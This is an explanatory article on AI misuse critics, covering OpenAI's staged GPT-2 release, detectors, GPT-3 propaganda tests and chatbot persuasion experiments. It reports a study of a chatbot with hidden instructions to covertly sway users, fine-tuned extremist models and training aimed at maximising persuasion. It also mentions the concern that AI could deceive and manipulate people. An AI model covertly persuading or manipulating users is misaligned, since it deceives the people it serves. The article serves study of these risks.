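# AI capability critics after GPT-2: persuasion, misinformation, addictive products and biological terror

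## What the capability critics worry about

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers (called parameters, or weights) until the predictions are good. Further training gets the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model with a conversational interface. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Since then governments, economists and think tanks have repeatedly worried about what people will do with language models that work.

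"Capability critics" are people who worry mainly about who will use the abilities that existing AI models have already shown, and for what. The label is descriptive, as they have no organisation or manifesto and disagree about a good deal. Most of their concerns are about propaganda and fraud, chatbots that users find hard to stop using, and the possibility that a model will help someone build a biological weapon.

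The scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus gave an early statement of the position in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* in March 2023. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine that matches people at nearly everything.) Marcus doubted that large language models (LLMs) were on the road to superintelligence, but thought this mattered less than people supposed, because a person or program of middling intelligence can do great damage with enough access to the world. He urged readers to think harder about "what criminals, including terrorists, might do with LLMs", and cited a warning from the European police agency Europol that such models would make online fraud faster, more convincing and larger in scale. He admitted that nobody knew the odds of the worst outcomes. He also worried about accidents caused by giving unreliable software too much access.

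### From ability to harm

The capability critics' argument has three steps:

1. The model can do X.
2. Some people want X done.
3. With the model, X becomes cheaper or easier.

The critics conclude that there will be more of a harmful activity, such as propaganda. Each step in their argument is a factual claim that could be false even if the others are true. For example, a model may write passable propaganda, and a foreign ministry may want some, but writing may be a small part of the ministry's costs if the hard part is getting anyone to read it. In that case, the model would change very little.

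Much of the dispute is about whether models make harmful tasks easier. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they already had, usually the internet. The *baseline* is the condition researchers compare the model against. In an invented example, 20 in 100 people finish a task with a search engine and 25 in 100 finish it with a model, so the uplift is five percentage points. If only two in 100 could finish it with no tools, a researcher who chose that baseline would report an uplift of 23 points for the same model. The results of trials testing whether chatbots help novices with biology depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

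Expected harm depends on more than uplift. It is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage a success does. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a similar breakdown. Safeguards on the model lower the chance of success with AI help, while measures elsewhere in society lower the chance of success without AI or the damage from a successful attempt. Five points of uplift in writing scam emails is a nuisance that banks and mail providers can absorb, but the same uplift in making a pathogen could greatly increase expected harm, even if very few people try.

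*Misuse*, in the strict sense, is harm that a person causes on purpose with a model that works as designed. It is hard to prevent because the underlying abilities are *dual use*, meaning they serve both good and bad ends. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) gives the standard example of models that help design drugs but may also help create new pathogens. It adds that once a developer releases a model's weights, AI spreads far more easily than nuclear technology, because copying a file requires no rare materials.

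### Three outlooks on one chatbot

Two other communities, AI safety and AI ethics, also study how AI might harm people, and outsiders often confuse them with the capability critics and with each other. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes AI safety as work on what happens when AI becomes capable enough to rival humanity for control, including the possibility of human extinction. It describes AI ethics as work on harms from present technology, such as bias, loss of privacy and AI's energy use. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) adds the mistreatment of workers and imbalances of power to the usual list of ethics concerns, but warns that these descriptions of both communities are stereotypes.

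| Outlook | Who causes the harm? | Does the model work as intended? | Does the ability exist yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | The AI system | No, it pursues goals that nobody meant it to have | Not in full, though researchers have seen some deception in current models |
| AI ethics | The companies and institutions that build and deploy it | Often yes, at other people's expense; sometimes no, as when it treats groups unequally | Yes |
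| Capability critics | The people who use it or sell it | Yes | Yes, at least in an early form |

Suppose a company releases a chatbot that is very good at changing people's minds.

A safety researcher would ask whether the system might someday use that skill for its own ends. Some people find this far-fetched because a program that only produces text cannot physically act. Häggström replies that it could deceive and manipulate people into acting for it.

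Someone in AI ethics would look at the arrangements around the product, including whose private conversations went into the training data and whether the messages rely on stereotypes about the groups they address. They would also ask how much influence over public debate one firm now holds, and what happens to the people who used to write the copy.

Capability critics worry because a chatbot does what its customers ask. A campaign can rent it to write a different message for every voter, and a swindler can use it to defraud pensioners. The company that runs it might tune it to keep lonely subscribers talking and paying. As evidence, these critics want to know whether the chatbot changes more minds than a competent human writer does, and at what price. Experiments can measure this now.

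### Where the lines blur

Real people and topics don't fit the table neatly. Häggström files misinformation and deepfakes under AI ethics, although a propagandist with a working model is a very clear example of what the capability critics worry about. Concern about biological weapons overlaps with AI safety. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which is safety research by title and purpose, plans for a world in which terrorists have advanced AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has a separate section on misuse that covers tests for dangerous abilities, limits on who can access them, and measures to prepare society.

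Time horizon doesn't separate the groups either. Häggström thinks people should stop contrasting "near-term" ethics with "long-term" safety, because many experts now expect the critical breakthroughs within years. The last column of the table is therefore the most likely to change. An ability that safety researchers only forecast becomes a concern for capability critics as soon as a released model shows it.

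Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, divide the field into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors". The reformers, who overlap with AI ethics, worry about misinformation, while the warriors, who talk about national security, fear terrorists and criminals. A forum post, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* (2023), places Marcus among the "realists", who worry about powerful people using AI. This group also includes critics of large technology companies and security hawks worried about China. Commenters objected that some prominent figures worry about both powerful people and extinction.

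Schneier and Sanders also allege that some of the talk about criminals and terrorists serves the leading AI companies, because the resulting rules would be expensive to obey and would hold back smaller competitors. That may well be true of some executives, but it does not bear on whether a model helps a terrorist. It is a good reason to want measurements from people who do not sell the models.

Bristow and colleagues attribute much of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety to disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. A capability critic doesn't have to take a position on that question. Bristow and colleagues also advise the field to test contested claims wherever it can, for example by studying whether current AI raises the risk of bioterrorism.

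### Human or AI, intended or not

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, has more exact terms for this distinction. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) takes 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts them by cause, using three variables. *Entity* is whether a decision or action by humans or by an AI system causes the harm. *Intent* is whether the harm is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, and *timing* is whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each variable also has an "other" category for mixed or unclear cases.

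The capability critics worry mainly about harm that people cause intentionally after an AI system is deployed. In the classic safety worry, the AI system itself causes the harm. A typical case from AI ethics is a system that becomes biased because its training data were incomplete, and that harm is unintentional.

The definition of intent is broader than everyday usage because it counts any expected outcome as intentional, whether or not anyone wanted it. If a company knows the design of its addictive product will leave some customers dependent and goes ahead for the revenue, that dependence is intentional, even if the company wishes nobody ill. It is unintentional if the company did not expect it. Neither case is clearly misuse in the strict sense, since harm was not the purpose. The capability critics' concerns therefore extend somewhat beyond misuse, and what a seller knew is important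 in deciding whether a harm was intentional.

Slattery and colleagues found that published frameworks divide their attention almost evenly between risks caused by humans (38%) and by AI systems (42%), and between intentional (35%) and unintentional (35%) risks. In an earlier edition of their database, which contained 777 risks, the combination that worries capability critics made up 17%, just behind unintended harm by deployed AI systems at 18%. These figures measure how often the frameworks mention a kind of risk, not how likely or severe it is. The team also concedes that dividing causes between humans and AI is a simplification, because many harms come from the two interacting.

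The repository's other classification, by type of harm, spreads the capability critics' concerns across several categories. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, a page on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, lists seven domains. It puts organised disinformation and weapons under malicious actors, falsehoods that a model spreads inadvertently under misinformation, and emotional dependence under human-computer interaction. Dangerous capabilities also appear under AI system safety, with a note that the resulting mass harm could come from malicious people, misaligned systems or simple failure. The capability critics share a view about causes, but their subject matter is quite mixed.

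### What governments, economists and think tanks bring

Governments can compel people and pay for things. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) mentions two examples. The US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers with robust screening, and the UK AI Security Institute has a programme that looks for where society is fragile by studying how AI is used in practice.

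Economists reason that competition rewards carelessness if a company can push the costs of an unsafe product onto others and customers cannot judge its safety. They call this a market failure, and the usual remedies are liability, inspection and labelling. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot whose maker earns more the longer people use it. Think tanks mostly turn such analysis into options for officials. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer edited at the Institute for Law & AI, set out a framework for policymakers and deliberately recommend no particular policy.

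### Where the defences belong

Even if all three steps of the capability critics' argument hold, the model may not be the right place to intervene. The best-known case against intervening there is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The paper treats AI as a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity or the internet, and argues that the main defences against misuse must sit downstream of the model, at the points where an attacker has to act in the world.

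Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a request is harmful depends on context the model may not have. In phishing, for example, a fraudster emails an employee to trick them into giving up a password. The fraudster needs a persuasive email, but so does every marketing department, and nothing in the request shows which of them is asking. The developer can make the model refuse both, which breaks a useful product, or allow both, which stops nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training models to refuse is inherently brittle, though they grant that it deters casual offenders. They would rely on spam filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training, which already work against human fraudsters. For biology, they point to controls on buying materials.

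Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, after the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is really "normal". The reply compares *nonproliferation*, which tries to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, with *resilience*, which tries to make society harder to hurt. Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation can delay access by a few months at most, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, follow closely behind the best closed ones.

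They also make concessions that their critics sometimes overlook. Their well-known argument that AI will spread slowly through the economy does not apply to attackers, who do not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. They admit that governments have done little about resilience, which requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, whereas restricting a few companies can take a single executive order.

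AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* agrees that such defences are valuable in the early stages, while AI is close to human level and controllable, but predicts that this period will be short. It argues that ordinary cybersecurity assumes the defender knows who is on which side and the attacker has limited resources, and that neither assumption would hold against an AI much more capable than its opponents. It also rejects the 2025 essay's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, arguing that human ability varies enormously and there is no reason the best human should mark the upper limit.

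Most of that reply concerns a hostile AI, so it largely fails to address the capability critics' cases. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* does address them, objecting that defensive technology would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, which it calls "a very strong requirement", and that the threat of retaliation does not deter terrorists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that defensive work can also help attackers, since a tool that finds software flaws for repair also finds them for attack.

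The downstream argument seems strongest for fraud, where filters already exist and any single failure is survivable. It is weaker for biology, where one failure could be a catastrophe. Screening orders is worthwhile whatever AI does, but that risk makes it hard to justify giving up any layer of protection, even an imperfect one inside the model.

*AI as Normal Technology* has least to offer on addictive chatbots, because the company that runs the model also sells the product, and little besides the law limits what it can do to customers. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, Narayanan and Kapoor's case for restraint does not extend to laws against the harms of AI that people already use. In a 2025 guide on their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the spread of AI companions and the damage done by models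 that flatter their users had surprised most observers.

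## OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2, 2019

Narayanan and Kapoor would place the main defences downstream of the model. With GPT-2, OpenAI tried the opposite approach and limited who could get the model.

OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research laboratory, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI had trained the model on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and GPT-2 could continue almost any opening passage for a page or more. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it did worse on technical subjects and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

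AI researchers usually published their trained models for anyone to download. OpenAI released a much smaller version of GPT-2 with a technical paper, and held back the full model, the training data and the training code. It was worried that people would use the full model to:

- write misleading news articles
- impersonate others online
- automate abusive or faked posts on social media
- automate spam and phishing

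People already did all of these things by hand, but OpenAI was concerned that GPT-2 would make them cheaper. It had little evidence of this yet. Its closest evidence was a demonstration that, after further training on Amazon reviews, the model could write reviews with a chosen star rating and product category. OpenAI called its decision to delay the release an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

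### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI eventually published all four sizes of GPT-2, in order from smallest to largest, an approach called *staged release*. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's full report on the episode, explains the reasoning. Larger models write more coherently, so they are probably more useful to a propagandist. Leaving time between releases lets researchers look for misuse of the smaller models before anyone has the larger ones, and gives the public time to grow more sceptical of what it reads.

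| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside it | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (124M) | Technical paper | Not surveyed |
| May | 355M | Sample text from all four sizes, for building detectors | 6.07 |
| August | 774M | A template agreement for sharing models with researchers | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion (1.5B) | A program that detects GPT-2's writing | 6.91 |

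Meanwhile, four institutions studied the unreleased models under agreement with OpenAI. The University of Oregon worked on bias, the University of Texas at Austin on detection, Cornell University on disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies on extremism.

### Did readers believe it?

The credibility scores in the table come from Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch. In their earlier work, a person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found these hand-picked articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine *New York Times* articles.

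Kreps and McCain removed the human editor for the later survey. OpenAI had each of the three larger models write 300 continuations of the first sentence of a *New York Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A simple program removed stray advertisements and similar text. About 200 people per model, recruited online, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a single score out of ten.

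Many readers complained that they couldn't follow the story's logic, and one noticed that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected it was fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written it.

The scores rose by 0.65 points between the 355M and 774M models, but by only 0.19 between the 774M and 1.5B models, which was not statistically significant. OpenAI said in November that this made it more inclined to release the largest model. By then the 774M model had been public for three months, so anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake news could already use it. By this measure, the 1.5B model would help them only slightly more.

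That argument about uplift over the 774M model is sound, but it has weaknesses. Kreps and McCain expected the gap to become statistically significant with more respondents. The average also matters less to a propagandist who can discard bad drafts, and the largest model's best stories did somewhat better. Of its 200 readers, 19 gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model. More generally, the baseline moves with every release. OpenAI had already taken the bigger step, from 355M to 774M, before this survey. A developer that compares each model only with its own previous release could end up releasing a far more capable model without any single comparison showing a large increase.

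The survey also tells us nothing about whether readers changed their minds about North Korea. Experimenters tested persuasion properly only later, with better models.

### Propaganda in four ideologies

The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism examined whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their own purposes. Its researchers made four versions of the model, one each for white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. They did this by *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model a little further on a narrow collection of text.

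They had no good way to measure ideology directly, so they looked at which words were distinctive of each version and used software to group the outputs by topic. The four versions quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources and mostly kept to their ideologies. There were lapses, such as when the far-right version produced several lines attacking Christianity before returning to its usual theme. The researchers planned to survey readers but had not yet done so, so they had shown that GPT-2 could imitate extremist writing but not that its output could recruit anyone.

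### Why 95% accuracy was too low

Publishing GPT-2 would be much less risky if software could reliably detect its writing. OpenAI built a detector that identified text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy, but said this was not accurate enough for the detector to be used alone.

Because people wrote most of the text online, even an accurate detector can flag more human posts than machine-written ones. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts and GPT-2 wrote 1% of them, or 100. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of text catches 95 of the 100, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 human posts, or 495. If the moderators delete all 590 flagged posts, they remove about five human posts for every one that GPT-2 wrote.

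OpenAI's test didn't have this problem because half of its samples were machine-written. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, the detector in the example would flag about 110 posts, only ten of them by mistake.

Detection would also be harder in real conditions than in the test. Short posts are more difficult to classify than long ones, and detectors are less accurate on text from fine-tuned models. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's simpler methods fell to 76% when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews. Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgement and with *metadata*, such as how quickly an account posts and how many accounts share an internet address.

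The Middlebury team found a more promising use for an imperfect detector in identifying accounts to investigate. GROVER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, missed most of the fine-tuned extremist text but almost never labelled human writing as machine-generated. If such a detector flags even one or two per cent of an account's posts, investigators have good reason to examine it, though they can't use the detector to determine which of the other posts are fake.

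### The search for misuse

OpenAI also looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misuse, including a few explicit plans, but no sign of anyone sharing malicious code or carrying out an attack at scale. Most of the people discussing misuse did not seem to understand the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. In November, OpenAI concluded that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

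This is decent evidence about amateurs, but it reveals little about intelligence agencies or organised criminals, who don't discuss their plans on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

### Objections at the time

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described academic language researchers' reaction to the delay, the day after the announcement, as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get into the news. OpenAI had made the reaction worse by letting selected news outlets try the model, as Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*.

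Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure what its motives were. The delay drew headlines, but nine months of surveys and legal negotiations would have been a laborious way to get them. OpenAI also blamed press coverage for the early talk of misuse on the forums it was monitoring.

Critics also complained that secrecy harms science. In August 2019, VentureBeat reported their concern that researchers who could not afford to rebuild the model could not check OpenAI's results. The Gradient, an online AI publication, had already published an open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. It later published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which disputed the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

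OpenAI shared the larger models privately with researchers while it published the smaller ones. This helped the four partner institutions but was hard to extend to many more. Solaiman and colleagues report that each agreement took detailed negotiation, and they warn against letting private sharing leave researchers with little computing power too far behind.

The most practical objection was that other people could build the model too. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, built a copy within months. According to *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), the project took about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of Leahy's own money, and Google donated most of the computing power. Leahy promised to publish the model on 1 July unless someone offered a convincing reason not to, but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Leahy also reported in a follow-up, *Addendum*,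 that the copy was significantly worse than the original.

In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the largest model. They had never worked on language models. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided, and report that their model performed much like OpenAI's on most of the standard datasets. They argued that if two students could do this, many other people could too, and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text. The students also published their training data, which people were still downloading nearly 500,000 times a month according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

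OpenAI expected others to replicate GPT-2, and said in its February post that the delay would initially limit how many organisations could publish such a model and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and in November it accepted that secrecy would no longer stop a motivated person. The delay therefore provided about six months before a comparable model was public. Leahy's change of mind suggests that persuasion helped a little, but a single group that wasn't persuaded could still make such a model public.

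The delay may even have encouraged people to copy GPT-2. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and co-wrote the announcement. In *Import AI 375* (2024), an issue of an AI newsletter, Clark suspects that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had just released it, because they would not have felt the urge to prove the company wrong. No company could have kept GPT-2 scarce for long anyway, because the cost of training such a model fell from around $50,000 in 2019 to around $250 in 2024, by Clark's estimate.

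### Was the caution a mistake?

Clark says every fear on the original list came true, but mostly much later, with far better models, and with less serious effects than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI had imagined misusers as skilled as itself, but misuse spread once products with simple interfaces let unskilled people use the technology. OpenAI also failed to foresee the use Clark considers probably the most disruptive, churning out low-grade web content for money. Clark regrets that the company ran so few experiments to support its claims, and cites the survey on fake news as the exception.

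In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the company's approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and attributed it to an old belief that AI would arrive in one sudden leap. The company now prefers to release systems and learn from how people use them. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped to plan the GPT-2 release, disputed this history. According to Nolan, Brundage said that the decision did not depend on the idea of a sudden leap, and that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. Brundage worried more that a company that needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it will slow down will nearly always keep releasing models.

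In 2019, OpenAI held a dinner in San Francisco to discuss GPT-2, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini went as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) still thinks OpenAI's fears about that model were unfounded, and says that it harmed nobody. But Carlini now describes this as being "right for the wrong reasons". GPT-2 was harmless because it was incompetent, and the people who worried about its successors had a point.

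What changed Carlini's mind was mainly the economics. A convincing fraudulent email, written for one particular victim, used to take a person hours or days of research, so criminals saved the effort for rich targets. A capable model can do the research in minutes for a tiny fraction of the price, and Carlini reckons that models had become 100 times cheaper in three years. At that point it becomes worth defrauding almost anyone. (Carlini wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, which sells such models.)

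Both sides of the 2019 argument have some support. OpenAI overestimated GPT-2, while many of its critics judged the broader concern about misuse by one weak model. The delay had fairly minor drawbacks and produced the first real measurements of how readers judge news written by GPT-2, but it would have been a poor way to stop a dangerous model from spreading.

### GPT-3 and easier propaganda

OpenAI introduced a much stronger successor, GPT-3, in 2020, and the Middlebury researchers tested it that September. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) found that it was significantly better than GPT-2 at producing extremist text and far easier to steer. They had spent 10 to 12 hours fine-tuning GPT-2 to imitate a single style of manifesto, and the fine-tuned model could write little else. With GPT-3, they needed only a few examples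 in the prompt, and the model could switch between ideologies and formats. They took their published samples from the first or second attempt.

This is good evidence that the work had become easier, since the same centre had tried similar tasks with both models. The claim that such text could radicalise people at scale is much weaker, because McGuffie and Newhouse did not measure its effect on any readers. They considered OpenAI's precautions strong, but worried that someone else would build a similar model without any.

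Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, showed some of GPT-3's writing to readers. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) tested the model on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 excelled at writing short messages on a theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It did reasonably well at rewriting news articles with a slant and could easily imitate the style of a conspiracy theory, although CSET did not know how potential followers would react.

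For the persuasion task, people chose the best of GPT-3's messages and showed them to survey respondents. After reading five short messages against sanctions on China, twice as many respondents opposed the sanctions. A doubling can be a small change if few people opposed them to begin with, and the result doesn't show whether a human propagandist would have done worse.

CSET concluded that GPT-3 worked best as part of a team, with a person to write the requests and edit the results. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reported CSET's judgement that no existing system could replace the entire Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind a disinformation campaign during the 2016 US election. CSET regarded its results as a low estimate, because a government would have more resources and fewer scruples. Since GPT-3's writing blended in so well with human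 writing, CSET advised defenders to target the fake accounts that spread propaganda rather than try to work out who wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor later made a similar recommendation, and the advice fits what OpenAI had learned from its detector.

### From published weights to server access

With GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights on its own computers instead of repeating the staged release, and let approved users send requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* dates the closed trial of this service to June 2020, and an exclusive licence for Microsoft to that September.

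Shevlane's Oxford thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, treats staged release and the API as successive attempts to control who gets what access to a model. Staged release delays publication, and once the weights are out, the developer can no longer control how the model is used. With an API, the company can monitor and filter requests and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. It can also tighten those rules after it learns of a new kind of misuse.

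The company also gains a product it can charge for and a good deal of power over its critics. CSET and the Middlebury centre could study GPT-3 only because OpenAI gave them access, which they would not have needed for a model they could download.

Offering GPT-3 only through OpenAI's servers held back copies for longer than the delayed release of GPT-2 did. *Publication decisions for large language models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that openly published models comparable to GPT-3 took more than two years to appear, while a public copy of GPT-2 appeared within six months. Much of the difference probably comes from cost, because GPT-3 was too large for two students to rebuild with some donated computing time.

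Keeping a model on a server also restricts access only while the weights stay there. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

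## Experiments on whether chatbots persuade people

The GPT-2 surveys measured only credibility. Researchers have since tested persuasion directly, mostly by paying people to discuss politics with a chatbot. Under those conditions, the best models now change opinions more than champion debaters do. The newest trial made a persuasive chatbot part of people's ordinary routines for eight weeks, and the chatbot had very little effect.

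### How researchers measure persuasion

In most of the experiments, participants first rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a political statement. The researchers then randomly assign them either to a chatbot instructed to persuade them or to a control group, which usually chats with an AI about an unrelated topic. Afterward, everyone rates the statement again. If the first group ends with an average of 58 and the control group with 50, the effect is eight percentage points. Some people give a different answer the second time whatever happened in between, and without a control group researchers could mistake those changes for persuasion.

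An effect of eight points can come from many people moving slightly or a few moving a long way, so it doesn't mean that eight in 100 people switched sides. Some studies therefore also count how many participants cross from opposition to support. Others report effects in *standard deviations*, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Careful studies contact the participants again weeks later, since a change of opinion that fades within minutes won't affect an election.

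Asking people how persuasive they find a message is much easier than measuring its effect. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that people's answers rarely match the actual effect. They criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such answers when it rated political persuasion by its o1 model a "medium risk".

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

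In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once. A company could try to influence its customers more subtly, and *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well that would work.

They built a chatbot much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them by chance into three groups for the next eight weeks:

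- **Control:** an ordinary chatbot.
- **Stealth:** a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- **Open persuasion:** an ordinary chatbot, and then, at the very end, one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the person's view of basic income.

The stealth campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions, about a basic income of $1,500 a month, as if it were a referendum. The open conversation shifted this hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points. The stealth campaign shifted it by one point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so its true effect on the vote could be zero.

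The stealth approach failed partly because basic income came up with too few participants. Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it touches on jobs, money and AI, which people discuss fairly often. But after five weeks, it had come up in conversation with only a third of the stealth group. They then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page, but by the end 40% of the group had still never seen basic income mentioned.

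The arguments that did reach people were also weak. A typical stealth conversation contained 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in a typical open one. Among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of open persuasion. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to argue saw more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

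A side experiment suggests that slanted instructions do shift opinions when people discuss the subject with the chatbot. Before the main trial, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media, and gave some of them a version that favoured it. That single task moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

Members of the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or to keep using it after the study. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that a company would lose customers if its chatbot covertly persuaded them. Any such loss might be slow, however, because during the trial the stealth group trusted the chatbot about as much as the control group did and used it about as often.

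This trial is the most realistic test so far. It should have made persuasion easier than in normal life, because opinions on basic income are relatively easy to change and the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. A determined company could still go further by retraining the model instead of only changing its instructions, or by slanting answers on many subjects over several years, though outsiders would then have more chances to catch it.

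### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The open conversation in that trial resembles the standard experiment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they continued for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

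Conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. When the researchers contacted participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others. The table shows the gains they measured.

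| What the researchers changed | Comparison | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Further training for persuasion, open-weight models | The same models without it | 2.3 |
| Further training for persuasion, commercial models | The same models without it | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | Instructions simply to be persuasive | 2.3 |
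| Personal details about the participant | No personal details | 0.4 |

**Size** makes models more persuasive, but by less than many people feared. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, reported a similar result for short written messages. In the larger study, two releases of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the later one differently. That difference is larger than the predicted gain from using a hundred times as much computing power.

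For the **further training**, the researchers trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about six points to about nine, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain on commercial models was much smaller, possibly because their drafts differ less. Training the open-weight models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect on their persuasiveness.

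The small model's result is probably the most troubling in the table for capability critics, because its developer can't withdraw the model and a propagandist could run it without a data centre.

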